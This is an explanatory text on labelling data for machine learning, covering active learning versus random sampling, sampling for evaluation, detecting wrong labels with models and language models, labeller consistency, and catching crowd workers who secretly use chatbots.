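The researchers hid the labels of existing datasets, gave each model a random 2.5% of them to start with, and let it choose which others to reveal. For text classification, they tested three kinds of model on four datasets and recorded accuracy after revealing 10% and 20% of the labels. With uncertainty sampling, a model trained on data it had chosen beat one trained on the same amount of random data in 17 of 24 cases and did worse in six. The average gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

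Models trained on data chosen by a different kind of model did better than those trained on random data in 20 of 48 cases and worse in 27, and scored 0.3 points lower on average. Items that produce uncertain predictions from one model may be easy for another, and the second model misses the ordinary examples that a random sample would have included. Lightman and colleagues had the same problem, because so many of their chosen solutions had wrong answers that they could not sensibly train an answer-based reward model on them. Mixing in random solutions did not help.

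Choosing items to suit the current model can be a drawback later, because labels often stay in use after that model is replaced. A hospital that collects tumour outlines for one model will probably want to train the next one on them too. Preference comparisons go out of date anyway, so chatbot developers lose less by choosing them to suit the current model.

The results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where chosen data were never worse than random data, even for training a different model from the one that chose them, and improved results by up to 1.7 points. All the models are old and lacked the broad pretraining that language models now get, so the size of the gains may not apply today. To find out whether a method beats random sampling on a new task, a project still has to label a random set as well, which uses up some of the labels it hoped to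 save.

The title of the first version of Romberg and colleagues' paper asked whether language models had made active learning obsolete. Most of their respondents thought it was not obsolete. Among the 138 who had ever been short of labelled data, 94% agreed that such shortages were still a limiting factor, and only 30% thought model-written data was a workable solution for their own tasks.

The survey collected details of 33 active learning projects from 2020 onwards. The people who ran them considered 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning was effective in only 67%. Where it fell short, they most often blamed unsuitable tools, the work of setting it up and poor results. About 15% mentioned unrepresentative data, and the same share mentioned data tied to one model. Still, those who ran 28 of the 33 projects would use active learning again.

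These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers emailed 601 people who had published papers on active learning, and such people are more likely than most to believe in it. The respondents also gave their impressions, and those whose projects labelled no random data for comparison can't know how well random data would have worked. Only two of the projects used a model with a billion parameters or more, so the survey provides little evidence about training chatbots.

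### Why some labels have to be random

Even a project that chooses all its training data well needs a random sample to test the finished model. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are easy, and its model gets 95% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on all scans is 91.5%. But if 80% of the labelled scans are hard because active learning chose them, sampling bias lowers the measured accuracy to 67%. The hospital might then reject a useful model, or believe that a change had helped when it had only improved results on rare cases.

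Google's experiment has this problem because the test adverts came from the same selection process as the training adverts. The kappa values therefore describe performance on borderline cases. The model trained on chosen labels had also learned from adverts like those in the test, which probably gave it an advantage over the model trained on crowd labels. Both models might do much better on ordinary adverts, most of which are plainly harmless, and might differ less.

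A random sample of 500 scans would measure an accuracy of 91.5% to within about 2.4 points in 95% of cases. That sample is large enough to decide whether the model is good enough to use, but far too small to detect a gain of 0.3 points like the one Lowell and colleagues found.

Random samples also work poorly for rare things. A sample of 500 from the 22,587 galaxies in the phone app would have had about a 40% chance of including any of the 23 lenses found there. A project can instead give some items a higher chance of selection, record that chance, and correct for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this every day to estimate the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. A model's scores make risky and widely seen items more likely to be sampled, and the correction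 keeps the estimate unbiased.

For example, suppose a project wants to estimate how many of a million views break the rules. A model marks 10,000 of the views as risky, and the project labels 500 of these and 500 of the other 990,000. Each labelled risky view then represents 20 views, and each of the other labelled views represents 1,980. If 140 of the labelled risky views and none of the others break the rules, the estimate is 140 × 20 = 2,800 violations, or 0.28% of all views, although 14% of the labelled views broke the rules. A single violation among the other 500 would add 1,980 to the estimate, so the project can't label only the views marked as risky.

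## Finding labels that are probably wrong

A project can estimate from a random sample how many of its labels are wrong, but not which ones. Checking every label would take about as long as labelling everything again. It is faster to have software flag the labels most likely to be wrong and have people recheck those.

Suppose 5% of 100,000 labels are wrong. A detector catches 80% of these errors and also flags 10% of the correct labels.

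| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |

People review 13,500 labels, of which about 30% are wrong. If they judge every one correctly, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. Without the detector, they would have to check 80,000 randomly chosen labels for the same result, about six times as many.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and because most of the labels they see are correct, many of their mistakes will turn a correct label into a wrong one. If the labels are yes-or-no answers and reviewers are right 90% of the time, 1,350 of the reviewed labels end up wrong. Adding the 1,000 errors that the detector missed brings the dataset's error rate to 2.35%. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, the dataset would have slightly more errors than before the review.

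Flagging also saves less when errors are rare. If only 0.5% of the labels were wrong, the same detector would flag 400 wrong labels and 9,950 correct ones, so reviewers would find an error in about one of every 26 flagged labels.

### Failed tests and split votes

A project can use gold-standard items to find unreliable labellers, then recheck their other labels. However, a short test will misjudge some labellers. Suppose everyone answers 20 gold-standard items, and the project rechecks the work of anyone who gets five or more wrong. This catches about 76% of labellers whose true accuracy is 70%, but also about 4% of those whose accuracy is 90%. If 1,000 labellers are 90% accurate and 50 are 70% accurate, the project will recheck the work of about 43 of the better labellers and 38 of the worse ones.

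A project can look for disagreement between labellers to find particular items whose labels may be wrong, and it can give more weight to labellers with better accuracy tables. But this method needs at least two answers per item, and it misses any mistake that all the labellers make.

### Disagreement with a model

A model can provide the second opinion instead. The more accurate the model is, the more likely it is that a disagreement is a labelling error. Suppose 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model then disagrees with the label on 23% of items, made up of 4% where the label is wrong and 19% where the model is wrong, so only about one disagreement in six is a labelling error. If the model is wrong just 1% of the time, 84% of disagreements are labelling errors.

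Most models also assign higher confidence to some classes than to others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a method that accounts for this.

1. Split the labelled items into, say, five parts. Train a model on four parts, use it to predict the fifth, and rotate until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had seen a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
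2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an item's probability for a class reaches that class's threshold, count the item as probably belonging there. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Enter the counts in a table of given labels against probable ones.
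5. Review or remove the items whose given and probable labels differ.

Suppose a project labels galaxies, and the thresholds are 90% for ellipticals, 75% for spirals and 40% for mergers, which are rare and hard to recognise. For one galaxy labelled "spiral", the model gives 50% to spiral, 45% to merger and 5% to elliptical. The method counts this galaxy as a probable merger, because merger is the only class whose probability is above its threshold. Simply comparing the label with the most likely class would miss the problem, since both are "spiral".

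| Given label | Probably elliptical | Probably spiral | Probably merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical (600 galaxies) | 440 | 55 | 5 |
| Spiral (350) | 12 | 260 | 8 |
| Merger (50) | 0 | 4 | 36 |

The given and probable labels differ for 84 galaxies. Another 180 reached no threshold, so they are not in the table. To allow for them, the method scales each row up to the full number of galaxies with that label, which raises the estimate to 102 errors, or about 10% of the dataset. Most of the errors in the table are spirals labelled as ellipticals, so it might help to rewrite the project's instructions on faint arms.

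The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. This is often reasonable, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub, but less so for galaxies, because volunteers misjudge faint spirals much more often than bright ones.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. They estimated the number of label errors in each dataset and flagged the same number of labels, starting with those whose predicted probability fell furthest below that of another class. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

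| Dataset | Labels | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true error rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged labels. For ImageNet, flagging reduced the number of images to check by 89%.

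A majority of workers agreed on the model's suggested label for only about half of the 2,916 ImageNet labels confirmed as wrong. In the other cases, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers could not agree. Many false alarms came from unusual but correctly labelled items, such as a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane. Deleting flagged items without review would therefore remove some of a project's most informative examples.

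Another method, in *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), tracks how the model's prediction for each item changes during training, since a model tends to learn wrongly labelled items late or not at all. Skywork filtered public preference comparisons using their disagreement with a reward model.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can check labels without training on them first. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to look for mistakes in existing text datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, the human label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

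Leading models are now much more accurate, so a label they disagree with is more likely to be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert review of 152 apparent model mistakes on three public benchmarks. Only four were real mistakes by the models. The other 148 were caused by errors in the benchmark or in the program that graded the answers. On two of the benchmarks, most of the errors were in the grading program, and checking the labels would not have revealed them. On the third, 18 of 22 cases came from errors in the benchmark itself.

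*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions, most of them questions on which leading models disagreed. Claude answered each question before judging its key, and did not see other models' answers. It flagged 136 keys. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, examined those 136 and still rejected 125. Clinicians can therefore start with those 125 questions instead of all 612. They still have to check the keys themselves, because two AI reviewers can make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

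Models can also suggest corrections. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers trained in logic found that about 42% of the translations in each dataset were wrong. The rate is high partly because FOLIO includes stories of about six sentences, and a single mistake makes the whole story count as wrong.

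The researchers then tested whether a language model could have directed the reviewers to the errors. The model marked each translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and supplied a new translation for those it marked wrong or uncertain. A simulated reviewer checked the uncertain translations first, then those marked wrong, then those marked right. Gemma 4, the best model tested, marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct translations as wrong.

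| Dataset | Share to review for 90% accuracy, in random order | Share to review with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 76% | 20% |
| MALLS | 76% | 5% |

Flagging alone cannot explain these savings. Raising FOLIO's accuracy from 57.5% to 90% required correcting 32.5% of the translations, but the reviewer looked at only 20%. At least 12.5 percentage points must have come from the model's own corrections, which nobody checked. For MALLS, where the reviewer looked at 5%, the model's corrections account for at least 27 of the 32 points. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake, whereas the two real reviewers initially disagreed about 7% to 9% of the translations.

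Automatic correction is riskier when the labels are already good. On a third dataset, whose translations were all correct, the models' changes lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Brunello and colleagues advise testing a model on a small checked sample before relying on it for new data.

Statistical signs can also point to flawed questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) ranks benchmark questions by such signs, and manual inspection confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the top 50. For example, some mathematics questions described growth or depreciation at a constant percentage rate, but the answer key treated the change as linear.

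### Comparing tumour outlines with written reports

A record made for another purpose can be better evidence than a second opinion on the same item. For example, a hospital radiologist writes a report on each scan, describing any tumours. In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) used these reports to produce and check 1,153 tumour outlines for a public collection of 25,494 CT scans from Stanford's hospital. The outlines cover nine organs, including the spleen, bladder and stomach. Few or no public outlines existed for these tumours, so the team had no good model to start from.

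1. The researchers trained a model on scans and reports alone, without any outlines. It learned to mark tumours that matched the number, size and location in the report.
2. The model gave every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of being part of a tumour.
3. A language model extracted the tumours' number, diameters and locations from the report. Software then changed the draft to match, for instance by erasing tumour tissue far from the reported organ and adjusting the volume.
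4. The software compared the draft before and after these changes. A low overlap meant that it had needed to change a lot, so the outline was probably unreliable.
5. Radiologists corrected the outlines with the lowest scores, for example the lowest 50 for each type of tumour, with the report in front of them.
6. The researchers retrained the model on the corrected outlines and all the reports, and repeated the process from step 2.

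The comparison in step 4 matters because the software can make a bad outline fit the report. If the report describes a tumour in the spleen and the model misses it, the software still outlines one there, wherever the model's probabilities are highest. The outline is in the right organ and is the right size, but it may be in the wrong spot. Because the original draft had almost nothing there, the overlap is low and a radiologist looks at the case.

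Four radiologists finished the work in three rounds over five months. To measure the time saved, one radiologist outlined the tumours in 20 randomly chosen scans both by hand and by correcting a draft. The order alternated so that remembering a scan would not always favour the same method.

| Tumours in the scan | By hand | Correcting a draft | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small only (up to 2 cm) | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.3 times |
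| Larger | 52 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.9 times |

At these rates, correcting drafts for all 1,153 outlines would save 250 to 650 hours, depending on the mix of sizes. The speedup is well above the one and a half times that Meta's system achieved for phrases with matching objects. Tracing a tumour through many slices takes longer than outlining an object in a photograph, so a usable draft replaces more work. The radiologist can also use the report to see where to look.

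But the test covered only one radiologist and 20 scans, and other radiologists may work at different speeds. The timings also measure the value of the drafts, not of the flags. Radiologists checked the final outlines for all 1,153 cases, so the score determined which cases they saw first but did not let them skip any.

The correct outline is itself uncertain. When two radiologists outlined the same tumours, in a set of 90 outlines, the average overlap was only 53%. The measure is

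overlap = 2 × shared volume / (volume of the first outline + volume of the second)

so two outlines of 1,000 voxels each would have 530 in common. For pancreatic tumours, an earlier study found a typical overlap of 86%. A radiologist who corrects a flagged outline may therefore replace one defensible version with another. The labels are still useful. On scans from the same hospital, a model trained on the outlines and reports had an average F1 score of 74% for detecting tumours, compared with 51% for a classifier trained on the reports alone.

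Comparing an outline with the radiologist's report catches only some kinds of error. The report gives a tumour's size and organ but not its exact edge, so a confident outline of the right size in the wrong part of the organ would get a high score. The comparison also can't reveal a tumour that the radiologist overlooked.

### When a doubtful label is an opinion

People can give different labels without anyone being wrong. Brunello and colleagues found that 51% of the MALLS sentences had more than one defensible translation into logic. For judgements of emotion, morality or harm, a tool for detecting wrong labels may mostly flag people whose views are unusual.

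*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) proposes a way to check such labels. The method gives a language model a list of labelled examples that includes the item being checked, then asks it to label that item. The model could copy the existing label, so if it gives a different one, the original probably fits badly, and the method replaces it with the model's. Human evaluations supported the corrections overall, but a project that wants to record a range of opinions could lose the rarer ones this way.

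Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked whether labellers have stable opinions. They used a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They counted people as consistent if their ratings varied relatively little within topics.

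The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers then drew five labellers at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Removing the inconsistent labellers changed the majority vote on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the inconsistency as a sign that many people have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot. Their measure does not establish this, because someone who judges each request on its details and pays little attention to its topic would also look inconsistent. Changing who votes can reverse close verdicts in any case. In the paper's appendix, there are 17 reversals when only consistent labellers vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers produces a better reward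 model.

Asking the same person about the same item twice is a more direct test, because differences between people can't explain conflicting ratings. In another dataset, one labeller rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. When people rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

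Repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. Each labeller needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate of their consistency. A labeller who consistently misunderstands the instructions will still pass this test, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the project meant something else.

These results suggest that projects should handle flags on opinions differently from flags on facts. An expert can settle a disputed label when the question has a right answer. When it does not, the project should keep the different answers and remove only those from people who often contradict themselves on identical items.

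### When the detector shares the mistake

A detector cannot find a labelling mistake that its model also makes. If most volunteers call faint spirals elliptical, a model trained on their answers will do the same, and confident learning will not flag those labels. Correct labels from the few volunteers who noticed the arms may be flagged instead, as could those from volunteers who rightly disagreed with Gravity Spy's overconfident classifier.

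A more powerful model is not necessarily better at finding wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that large image classifiers reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more than small ones did, because they had learned the patterns in the labels more thoroughly.

Labels that people made with a machine's help have the same weakness. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, labellers who adopted a language model's suggestions also felt more confident in their answers. If the same model later checked the labels it had suggested, it would find few errors.

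Labellers can also use chatbots secretly. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

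The survey doesn't show what share of labellers use chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 30% to 40% for crowd workers on a writing task, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Both figures are for written answers, and the share may be much lower for labels that take one click.

Paid labellers at the leading companies also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them had used it and showed Cox an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation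 typical of AI and very fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which an internal document describes as unreliable.

Clues in the wording can't reveal chatbot use in preference comparisons, because a click on "A is better" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. Labellers who copy the same chatbot agree with each other more than careful labellers do, so checks based on agreement can even favour them. They also pass any gold-standard item that the chatbot can answer.

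Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that allows for this. The project has a chatbot answer the same questions, then looks at questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Within that group, each labeller's score is

agreement with others on the same question − agreement with others across different questions

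Among comparisons where the chatbot chose A, two careful labellers might agree 80% of the time when they label the same comparison, but their labels might match only 60% of the time when they come from two different comparisons. Their score is the difference, 0.2, and it is above zero because they have noticed something about the individual answers that the chatbot's choice does not reveal. Two people who copy the chatbot choose A every time, so their labels match 100% of the time in both cases and they score zero.

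The researchers tested this on real labels by replacing some labellers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a method scored a randomly chosen original labeller above a randomly chosen cheat, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Method | Preference comparisons, average | Preference comparisons, worst tenth of trials | Toxic comments, average |
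|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other labellers | 65% | 40% or less | 60% |
| Dawid-Skene | 68% | 41% or less | 85% |
| Agreement beyond the chatbot's answers | 85% | 77% or less | 91% |

In their worst trials on preference comparisons, the two older methods rated honest people below cheats more often than not. A project that dismissed labellers based on those ratings would make its data worse. The new method did much better, but it works best when the project uses the same chatbot as the cheats, and it is less reliable against people who mix their own judgement with the chatbot's. Some of the original labellers may also have been cheating, which would make every method look worse than it is.

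A project can find out what its detector misses by having trusted people relabel a random sample of the unflagged items, without seeing the existing labels or using a chatbot. In the example of 100,000 labels, 1,000 of the 86,500 unflagged ones were wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain about six errors. If it contained 30 errors, the detector would be missing about 5,000 instead of 1,000.
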